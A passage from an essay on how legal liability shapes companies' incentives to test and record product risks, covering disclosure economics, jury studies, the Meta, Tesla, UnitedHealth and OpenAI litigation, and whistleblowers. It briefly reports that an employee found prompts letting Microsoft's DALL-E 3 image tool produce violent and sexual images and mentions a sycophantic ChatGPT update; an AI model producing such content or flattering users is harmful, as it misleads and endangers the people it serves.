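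In one example, only a quarter of the products are the safer kind, so average harm is $55. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that hasn't tested can sell only to the keenest tenth of buyers, at $15, and makes $1.50 per potential buyer. A firm with a good result can sell to everyone at $10 and makes $10, while a firm with a bad result sells to the keenest tenth at $10 and makes $1. Before paying for the test, a firm that tests therefore makes an average of 0.25 × $10 + 0.75 × $1, or $3.25, which is $1.75 more than it would make without testing. Even the cheap test costs $2, so no firm tests.

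Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and the firms with cheap tests run them. The firms that disclose nothing are the half that never tested and three-quarters of the half that did. Average harm among these silent firms is (0.5 × $55 + 0.375 × $60) ÷ 0.875, or about $57. A silent firm now makes $1.29 per potential buyer, while a firm that tests makes $3.46 on average. The $2.18 difference covers the cost of the cheap test. Society gains because many people who would have stayed away now buy a product they know to be safer.

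In the other example, four-fifths of the products are the safer kind. The firms with cheap tests run them whether or not disclosure is voluntary, so making it voluntary doesn't lead to more testing. It only lets some firms sell the more harmful product to people who would be better off without it.

| Per potential buyer | Safer products rare (25%) | Safer products common (80%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
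| Value of a test to the firm, mandatory disclosure | $1.75 | $2.20 |
| Value of a test to the firm, voluntary disclosure | $2.18 | $5.33 |
| Net benefit to society, mandatory disclosure | $1.50 | $7.90 |
| Net benefit to society, voluntary disclosure | $1.63 | $7.00 |

Voluntary disclosure can do better than mandatory disclosure only if a duty to disclose would stop some firms from testing, and if the lost tests would have been cheap and produced enough good news. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple general condition beyond that. In an earlier version of the article, they point out that mandatory disclosure always did better in a 1994 model by Shavell, where sellers captured the whole benefit of what buyers learned and so had the right incentive to test (Polinsky and Shavell 2006).

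This is a weaker argument against disclosure duties for AI than it may look. Voluntary disclosure produces gains only through good results, and people who use a product with a hidden bad result don't benefit from its maker's test. The model also assumes that firms can't repair their products. Suppose that in the first example a firm with a bad result could make its product the safer kind for $5 per potential buyer. It would make $5 after the repair instead of $1, and a test under mandatory disclosure would be worth $4.75. The firms with cheap tests would run them under either rule, and none would have a bad result to hide. A duty to disclose therefore mainly discourages testing for faults that are expensive to fix.

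Polinsky and Shavell then add liability to their analysis. Under negligence, firms take reasonable care, never have to pay, and behave as before. Under strict liability, buyers are fully compensated and need not worry about the risk, so it doesn't matter which disclosure rule applies. This favours strict liability, but only if victims are reliably paid. If they have only a one-in-ten chance of compensation, buyers still need to know the risk.

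The model also leaves out the risk of a test result becoming evidence against the company, which the company's lawyers would think of immediately.

### How jurors react to a written risk analysis

In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (2015) describes two experiments he ran on this with mock jurors. In the first, 489 people eligible for jury service each read one version of a case about deaths caused by a car's electrical system. A safer design would have cost $400 a car, or $40 million in all, and would have prevented ten deaths, so each life saved would have cost $4 million. The courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the company had changed the design for future cars. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any and how much. The second experiment, with 206 people, tested two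 ways of making the analysis look better.

| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Second experiment: analysis by a staff engineer, not used in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
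| Second experiment: analysis, plus an account of how similar studies had made the cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The median award against the company that followed the regulator's own method was ten times the median against the company that hadn't done an analysis. Viscusi suspects that jurors treated the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message. Even the most favourable presentation of the analysis only lowered the median award to what it was with no analysis.

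Viscusi thinks the company in his scenario was right not to make the change, because it would have cost $4 million per life saved and the regulator valued a life at $3 million. But he also puts economists' median estimate at the time at about $7 million, and at that value the company should have made the change. So the jurors who wanted to punish it may have had good reason to, but that doesn't explain why they punished it more when it had done the analysis.

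Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reviewed the book that collected this and related research. He accepted that the effects were real but thought the book's presentation was slanted and ignored retribution as a purpose of punitive damages. He noted that ExxonMobil had paid for part of the research but did not discount it for that reason. If punishment is partly about blame, a company that expected ten deaths and went ahead may deserve more punishment than one that never considered the risk. Even if that is fair, it gives other companies a reason not to analyze their risks.

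In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after six people were burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs used an old GM memo that put the benefit of preventing fuel fires at no more than $2.40 a car, when moving the tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis*, recalculated the benefit at $7 million a life and got $77 a car, which would have justified moving the tank. Jurors may therefore have been punishing a bad decision as well as a callous memo. The paper also describes a $250 million punitive award against Chrysler over a minivan door latch that would have cost 50 cents a vehicle to replace. Judges later cut the award against GM to about $1.1 billion and threw out the one against Chrysler, but executives still remember the publicity about the original awards.

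In Viscusi's view, verdicts like these taught American carmakers to stop writing such analyses. The report on GM's ignition switch mentions no systematic study of the safety trade-off, and GM had told its staff to avoid the word "defect". This gives his view some support, but missing documents are weak evidence of a motive. GM's engineers had classed stalling as a matter of convenience, so they had little reason to do a safety analysis.

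An AI provider creates a similar document when it records why it accepted a 3% rate of dangerous answers. Its lawyers can reasonably worry about how a jury would interpret that document.

### Meta's internal research

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published articles based on research that former employee Frances Haugen had taken from Facebook (now Meta). One reported that the company knew Instagram harmed some teenage girls. That month Mark Zuckerberg emailed two senior colleagues to ask whether the company should change its approach to research on social harms. A court unsealed the email in 2026, and 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* reproduces part of it. "Apple, for example, doesn't seem to study any of this stuff," he wrote, adding that this had worked "surprisingly well" for Apple. He also complained that because his company reported more child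 abuse material, the problem looked worse on its platforms and the company drew more criticism.

9to5Mac objected that Apple has less to study because it doesn't run a social network. But Zuckerberg had noticed people blaming the company that had figures and not the one that had none, whereas buyers in Polinsky and Shavell's model think worse of a silent firm. If the public reacts as he observed, a company loses even less by not looking for flaws than it does in the model.

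The email is evidence of a motive for doing less research, but it does not show that Meta did less. Its researchers were still studying teenagers in 2022 and 2023, and most of the later allegations are that lawyers interfered with that work.

Jason Sattizahn, who researched Meta's virtual-reality products, is the best-known accuser. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had manipulated research to cover up dangers, especially to children. Five other current and former employees joined him in the disclosures. Meta replied at the time that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. Sattizahn later testified against the company in New Mexico and Tennessee, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). Xu Yuan (2026), in *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings,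 Tennessee jury hears*, reported testimony that Meta had unethically suppressed and interfered with research on users' experience.

Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst, giving the company's side, told the Tennessee jury that Meta shouldn't publish its research on users. He said a famous leak had shown him how such work gets "misinterpreted and misrepresented". That risk is a fair reason not to publish research, but it doesn't justify changing what colleagues read inside the company.

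Evidence about such changes came out in August 2026 at a federal trial in Oakland, California, where a group of states accused Meta of hiding the harm its platforms did to young people. Jurors saw a chat in which a member of Instagram's wellbeing team wrote about avoiding "more facebook files", a reference to The Wall Street Journal's 2021 series. MLex reported that lawyers had changed "worried" to "caring deeply" in a document, and that a Meta employee testified that the two meant the same thing.

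According to Law360's *'News To Me'*, the states showed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teen safety to minimise the chief executive's "litigation exposure risk". The chief executive told the jury, "this is all news to me."

This kind of edit keeps a number from plaintiffs, and it can also keep the number from the person who could order a fix. Because California ties punitive damages to what senior people knew and did, that person's ignorance may further protect the company.

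### Whether the lawyers' advice is privileged

The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 over harm to teenagers. Meta handed over four sets of researchers' messages in discovery, then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. The messages date from November 2022 to July 2023, when the federal litigation that led to the Oakland trial was already under way.

In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers to remove parts of a study showing that the company knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. A third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health, and the fourth was about a presentation, intended for executives, on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

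To use the crime-fraud exception in the District, a party must show probable cause to believe that the client sought a lawyer's help with a crime or fraud and that the lawyer's advice was misused. Probable cause means reasonable grounds, which is far short of proof. The exception can also cover other misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system".

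Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia applied the crime-fraud exception to Meta's attorney-client privilege on 23 October 2025, in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. She noted that Meta's lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research. She found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed this advice to obscure its potential liability, but added in a footnote that whether Meta had acted on the advice was not before her. She rejected the District's separate argument that Meta had waived its privilege when an executive denied in a 2021 interview that the company hid research.

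Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said it had not deleted or destroyed any research findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

Meta then asked the District's appeals court for a writ of mandamus, an emergency order to a lower court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had filed a brief supporting Meta, reports that the court refused on 16 July 2026 because it saw no "clear and indisputable error". That standard is hard to meet, so the refusal does not mean the court agreed with Judge Williams's reasoning.

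The federal court in California went the other way in June 2026. Berman, in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, quotes the ruling at length. It dealt with the same four documents, but the plaintiffs there had alleged a specific wrong, spoliation, which means destroying evidence or altering it irreversibly. The court agreed that advice to do that could lose its privilege. It then looked for lost evidence and found none:

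- Researchers had discussed changing the wording of the study proposal but apparently hadn't done so in the end, and Meta had already produced seven versions of the study.
- Researchers did change the slides, but Meta still had the earlier versions. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Peter Kang had ordered it on 18 May to hand over the original.

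The court left the plaintiffs free to try again if the earlier versions turned out not to exist.

The courts differed partly because each applied its own law. The federal court noted that the District's test isn't identical to the one it had to follow. The courts also asked different questions. Judge Williams asked whether the advice helped Meta obscure its liability, while the federal court asked whether any evidence was gone. Meta's statement that it deleted nothing is a good answer to the federal court's question but largely doesn't address Judge Williams's.

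The federal approach works well when a lawyer rewrites a finding, because plaintiffs can compare the two versions. It works badly when a lawyer gets a study redesigned before anyone runs it, because the old draft may show which question the researchers dropped but can't show what they would have found.

In August Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the Oakland trial, ruled on some of the same evidence using different reasoning. Meta wanted to keep Sattizahn from testifying about what its lawyers had told him, but she refused to issue a blanket order, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). Federal courts in her circuit decide whether a communication is privileged by looking at its primary purpose, and she considers a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice, which isn't privileged. Even when the advice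 is privileged, a researcher can testify about what a report contained before and after it was changed. She protected one exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram, and Meta pointed out that a state judge in Los Angeles had restricted his testimony.

If other judges adopt her view, plaintiffs could often get such messages without proving crime or fraud, and companies would find it harder to shield research by having a lawyer comment on it. But Meta settled days later, in a deal covering 47 states (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*), so the Oakland jury never judged the lawyers' edits.

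### What the law does to soften the problem

Rule 407, the federal rule that keeps plaintiffs from using a later safety measure as proof of fault, deals with one part of this.

The rule protects repairs much better than it protects research. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court held that a study the manufacturer did after a crash was not itself a remedial measure, so the jury could hear about it. The rule also doesn't stop plaintiffs from obtaining records of a repair in discovery. They can use the repair at trial for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company denies it was.

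The rule also covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's injury. If a provider patches its model in May and the remaining flaw hurts someone in June, that person can use the patch as proof of fault. Providers update hosted models so often that many plaintiffs will be in this position. California's state courts give companies even less protection, because the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that California's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims.

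The other protection is the duty to test, as in the *Borel* asbestos case. Under this duty, a company that stays ignorant of a flaw risks liability. Anthropic built a sycophancy test in 2022, so a plaintiff could argue that OpenAI should have had one by April 2025. Showing that nobody else in the industry tests either is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have lagged behind in adopting new devices.

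But a plaintiff has to show that a reasonable test would have found the fault. If a model gives dangerous dosage advice in 3% of a certain kind of conversation, a test of 100 such conversations has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of catching it at least once. If the model does so once in 10,000 conversations, the same test has a 1% chance, and the company would need about 30,000 conversations to reach 95%. A court might well find it unreasonable to expect that many, though automation is making such testing cheaper. Some courts also don't recognise failure to test as a separate wrong. A California appeals court took that view in *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a breast implant case, so a plaintiff in California still has to prove a defective design or an inadequate warning.

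The larger problem is that the law usually punishes companies more heavily for harm from flaws they knew about. The company in the earlier example expects to keep $14 million of its $20 million monthly gain because it has only a one-in-ten chance of paying for the $60 million of harm. Suppose that the company cannot partially repair the system, and that a written test report would double the chance of payment and triple the damages. The expected cost would then be 0.2 × 3 × $60 million, or $36 million, and the company would withdraw the system. That is the right result, but managers who suspect a flaw can foresee that confirming it would cost the company $14 million a month.

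To remove this temptation, the law would have to make the company that never looked expect to pay at least $20 million a month. Plaintiffs can seldom win punitive damages against a company that didn't know, and without them the chance of payment would have to rise from one in ten to one in three. Courts can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they generally want proof that someone strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid learning it, which few executives put in writing.

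Even so, AI providers test their models extensively and publish many of the faults they find. They need most of those tests to improve their products, so they run them despite the legal risk. That risk probably matters more for studies that are mainly about harm to users rather than the model's abilities, such as a search of conversations for signs of distress. OpenAI had no such search in early 2025, though there is no evidence that fear of lawsuits was the reason.

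Rule 407 and the duty to test are therefore worth having, but they don't give companies a financial reason to look for expensive faults. Viscusi proposes a safe harbour, or legal protection, for companies that analyse their risks properly. Regulators could also require particular tests. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could control testing perfectly, a duty to disclose would no longer discourage testing. Actual rules are much narrower. American bicycle makers, for example, have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A list of required tests for language models would have to change far more often than one for bicycles.

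## How internal knowledge becomes public: court discovery and whistleblowers

Legal risk may lead companies to write less down, but most still keep many records of their systems' faults. Those records usually become public because someone sues and obtains them through discovery, or because an employee leaks them.

### From a complaint to a public document

In an American federal court, plaintiffs have to describe the wrong before they see the company's records. The company normally then asks the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge will do so unless the complaint contains enough facts to make the claim plausible. People hurt by a chatbot sometimes have good evidence already. Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI in August 2025 after his suicide at 16, had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. (OpenAI denies responsibility.) But a patient whose insurer stops paying for care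 may have only a letter that doesn't mention software.

The ruling on dismissal also limits what comes later, because plaintiffs can demand only material that bears on the claims the judge leaves standing.

A company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. For a language model, these could include the weights of the version in use, its standing instructions and filters, its test results and users' conversations. Conversations are the easiest to lose, since providers routinely delete many of them. If a company carelessly loses electronic records it should have kept, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge only to offset the harm to the other side's case. The judge may tell jurors to assume the records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to keep them from the plaintiffs. A company that deleted records before it had reason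 to expect a lawsuit usually faces no penalty.

The plaintiffs then send written requests for documents, and the company produces them or objects. If the two sides can't agree, a judge weighs the value of the material against the burden of producing it, a test lawyers call proportionality. Plaintiffs do better if they know what to ask for. Someone who asked OpenAI for sycophancy tests of its April 2025 update would have got nothing, because the useful evidence was in a Slack channel about HH, the staff's name for the update. Plaintiffs can learn such names in depositions, where they question employees under oath. They can also require the company to choose and prepare a witness to testify on its behalf about listed topics.

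A company can withhold privileged documents, but it has to list them in a privilege log with enough detail for the other side to judge whether the claim is justified. The plaintiffs in the Meta cases could argue about the lawyers' advice to researchers in much more detail than a log entry would have allowed, partly because Meta had handed over the messages before claiming privilege.

Most of what a company produces in discovery still isn't public. A protective order usually lets each side mark documents as confidential, and the other side may then use them only in that case. With AI systems, the restrictions can also be physical. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI over copyright had to inspect its training data in a single room in San Francisco, on laptops the company supplied (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

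The public generally has a right to see documents that a party files to support an argument, though a judge can seal them for good reason. Documents that the parties exchange but never file stay private. The public therefore sees mainly what one side found useful, such as the messages about Meta's AI companions that New Mexico filed.

A settlement can end the process at any point. In January 2026, the companion chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits before any reached a jury. Even a settlement with public terms stops further evidence from coming out at trial. According to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Meta settled with the states about a week into the Oakland trial, before Zuckerberg had testified.

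### The crash data Tesla said it didn't have

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked car, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

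After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company, which can use it to make an "augmented video" of what the car's systems were detecting and doing. Benavides Leon's family sued in April 2021, and in May 2023 the plaintiffs asked for the crash data and the video. Tesla produced camera footage and some logs but maintained that the car had never sent a complete snapshot. Tesla had searched its servers for the snapshot under two identifiers and had not found it.

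The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla. Electrek (2025), a website about electric vehicles, reports that the upload happened within about three minutes of the crash. Tesla admitted that it had possessed the data from the start and explained, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did."

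The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida to declare them the winners, or at least to treat the defect as proved. She refused in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), which has since become public. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but she saw too little evidence that it had withheld the data on purpose or tried to destroy it, and the plaintiffs had everything they needed three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to reimburse their costs of obtaining and testing the data. Electrek's account accuses Tesla of years of deception, which goes well beyond her finding.

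Reimbursement is a mild penalty, and Tesla had already offered it. If a company pays only what its failure cost the other side, and only when the other side discovers the failure, it has little financial reason to search harder.

The jury may have added a heavier penalty. Bolado (2025) reports in *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* that jurors watched a deposition in which a Tesla software engineer couldn't explain how the Autopilot data had been deleted or moved. In August 2025 they found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla later argued the evidence about missing data was irrelevant and had misled the jury. The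 verdict doesn't show how much that evidence contributed to the award.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal was still pending that July, when business groups filed a brief supporting it, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

A Florida state judge was harsher on Tesla in a different case, finding that the company had acted wilfully or with deliberate disregard of two discovery orders from autumn 2023 (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had handed over 123,000 pages of reports, videos and testing documents in July 2025.

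The Key Largo plaintiffs were lucky that the police had kept a second copy of the data. A chatbot user may have saved a conversation, but a hosted model and its test results are normally stored only on computers the provider controls.

### What UnitedHealth's alleged error rate measures

Gene Lokken, an elderly man in Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in May 2022. His insurer, part of UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurance company, stopped paying for his care that summer. In November 2023 his estate and other plaintiffs sued over nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The plaintiffs say the program estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with six million others in a database.

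The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors and disciplined staff who departed from the estimates. They also allege that it knew the model had a "90% error rate". UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services arm, said the tool helps inform families and care providers and does not make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

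In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients appeal. That figure covers only appealed denials, so it isn't the error rate for all of the program's predictions. The plaintiffs make the claim "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but can't yet prove it. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.

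If patients appeal 0.2% of denials and win 90% of those appeals, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials, so the share that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98% of the total. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials. But many of these patients are too ill to appeal even with a strong case.

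Even the true share of wrong denials wouldn't be the program's error rate, because a denial also depends on how staff used the estimate, and patients have nothing to appeal when an estimate is too generous. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denies the 90% figure and suggests it comes from data on the whole market for Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans that the US government funds mainly for older people.

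Discovery could replace this guesswork with internal figures, but the surviving claims limit what the plaintiffs can obtain. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the case because federal Medicare law overrides many state-law claims. He let the contract claims proceed. They rest on the theory that UnitedHealth promised that physicians and clinical staff would make coverage decisions, but used AI instead. UnitedHealth could lose on that theory even if the program made no errors.

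Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins decided what the company had to hand over in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026):

| Subject | Must produce | Need not produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program | Documents analysing or discussing it, records of its development and approval, developers' names | Its data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
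| Oversight | The AI Review Board's records on the program and the names of its members | |
| Investigations | Government investigations into AI in these care decisions | Internal investigations |
| Money | Expected savings on this kind of care from buying naviHealth | Overall revenue and profits |
| Staff | Performance, pay and discipline records for those who recommend care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |

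The plaintiffs can therefore read what UnitedHealth's staff wrote about the program, including any study of its accuracy, but they can't inspect how it works or test it themselves. If the company never measured the program's error rate, the case may end without anyone knowing what it is.

The documents have been slow to arrive. UnitedHealth asked to begin with only the named plaintiffs' cases, but the court refused in September 2025. The company then got an extension to produce tens of thousands of documents (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). In September 2026, Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026, *Scheduling Order*). At that point, no court had allowed the case to proceed on behalf of other patients.

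### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The publishers suing OpenAI say that it copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them, which is known as regurgitation. This harm is different from a death or a breakdown, but the evidence is in the same stored conversations. In January 2024 OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug", and the logs could show how rare it is.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds because users had chosen to delete some of those chats. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), OpenAI also argued that the few conversations it had destroyed could not make much difference because it had kept tens of billions of others.

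That argument works if the deleted conversations are like the rest. If regurgitation happens once in a million conversations, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 20 cases, and billions of extra logs would add little. But people don't delete conversations at random, and someone who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might well delete the chat. Taking a larger sample of the remaining logs can't correct for that.

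By agreement between the two sides, OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended as of 26 September 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). Wang separately ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI (2025) appealed to the district judge, arguing that disclosing so much was disproportionate and that Wang had downplayed users' privacy. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied after the judge ruled, having first removed or masked private information.

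In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company installed a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after the filter was installed could make the original fault look rarer than it was.

Vincent Monaco, OpenAI's chosen witness on these matters, had to sit for a second deposition in April because Wang found him badly prepared for the first. Currier, reposting a press report, says Wang put off deciding on sanctions until she knew how the second deposition went. On 9 July the publishers asked for sanctions, saying the second deposition had revealed that OpenAI could search its training data and logs for their articles and had already done so. OpenAI had told the court in September 2024 that it lacked tools to search the training data efficiently,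 and in May 2025 that it had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and of replacing millions of the logs they had requested for the sample. MediaPost reported that, in an earlier letter to the judge, they alleged that OpenAI had made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them on 24 occasions. They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, find that ChatGPT's logs show substantial regurgitation, tell the jury of this finding, and award them their costs.

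OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI also argued that the publishers had misdescribed routine discovery practices. An article republished by the Free Speech Center quotes OpenAI complaining that the Times was trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case.

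No ruling on the July motion had been reported by the autumn of 2026. Outsiders can't easily judge the motion because the publishers had to black out most of Monaco's testimony. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) quotes a lawyer for the Times as saying OpenAI "lied", but being wrong about a tool's abilities is different from lying about them. According to OpenAI, the publishers withdrew a key study of their own in October after it emerged that their lawyers had paid for it without disclosing the payment.

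The outcome will matter outside copyright law. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counts about 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI in the United States. If the company can search its logs for newspaper articles at reasonable cost, plaintiffs in those cases will argue that it can also search them for conversations about suicide.

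### Employees who went outside

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied internal documents, mostly research that her colleagues had already reported within the company. She gave them first to the Wall Street Journal, and also to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. Zuckerberg said the coverage painted a false picture of the company.

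Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram within weeks. State attorneys general opened the investigation that led to the Oakland trial, so her leak helped start the largest discovery effort against the company. But Facebook restricted access to some internal safety discussions, so a later employee in her position would have found less.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, where his team surveyed users about their past week. About 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances. In October 2021 he emailed his concerns to Zuckerberg and other executives. He told a Senate subcommittee two years later that Zuckerberg never replied. Meta said surveys like his had led to features such as warnings on hurtful comments, and in 2024 it introduced more restrictive accounts for teenagers.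 In August 2026 Béjar testified in Oakland that Meta still put profit ahead of safety in designing its products, the Associated Press reported. The settlement includes daily time limits and stronger parental controls, but it's impossible to separate his influence from that of the documents.

Lukasz Krupski, a service technician at Tesla in Norway, complained to managers about workplace safety. He says they harassed and eventually dismissed him for it. He had also discovered that he could open company files unrelated to his job, and he gave about 100 gigabytes of them to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which published its findings in May 2023. The files included more than 2,400 customer complaints about sudden acceleration. Tesla called the source a disgruntled former employee who had abused his access, and took him to court.

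The files contained customers' reports, which did not establish how often the cars were at fault. They also contained personal details of tens of thousands of Tesla workers. It is hard to trace any safety improvement to the files. Tesla recalled about two million American cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention, but the regulator had already been investigating since 2021.

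In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, could produce violent and sexual pictures. Jones reported this internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, and CNBC published examples of the images. Within days, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had used. The company said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns, and OpenAI said the technique Jones had sent it did not get around its safety systems.

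His case shows how a warning can go unaddressed when one company provides a model and another deploys it. Microsoft could change its own filters, but only OpenAI could retrain the model.

The 2024 complaint about OpenAI concerned its contracts with staff. In May of that year, Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from the promise. In July, anonymous whistleblowers told the SEC that the company's agreements had also required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding such reports. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and it had already changed its departure terms. It later published a policy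 on raising concerns.

In more recent disputes, companies and former employees disagree about why the employees were dismissed. Robert Gruendel, who ran product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he warned in writing that its humanoid robots were dangerous, including that they were strong enough to fracture a skull. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed an executive who had opposed its "adult mode". OpenAI cited alleged misconduct, which she denied, and said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

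### Which reports the law protects

The United States has many separate whistleblower laws, and most of them cover reports of lawbreaking. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report violations of securities law to the SEC, which can pay them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. An employee of an AI company can use these laws if the company has misled investors about a danger, but the danger alone is not enough.

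Some industries have their own whistleblower rules, but the chatbot industry does not. Federal law protects workers at car makers who report safety defects, and in 2021 the car safety regulator awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported defects.

In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report to the government or a manager what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation. In April 2025, no law required OpenAI to test for sycophancy or explicitly prohibited a flattering model. To be protected, a tester on its Model Behavior team would have had to argue that releasing HH was an unfair business practice or something similar, which would have been difficult for someone who thought the model felt slightly off. Meta's child safety staff would have had a better argument, since many laws protect minors from sexual material.

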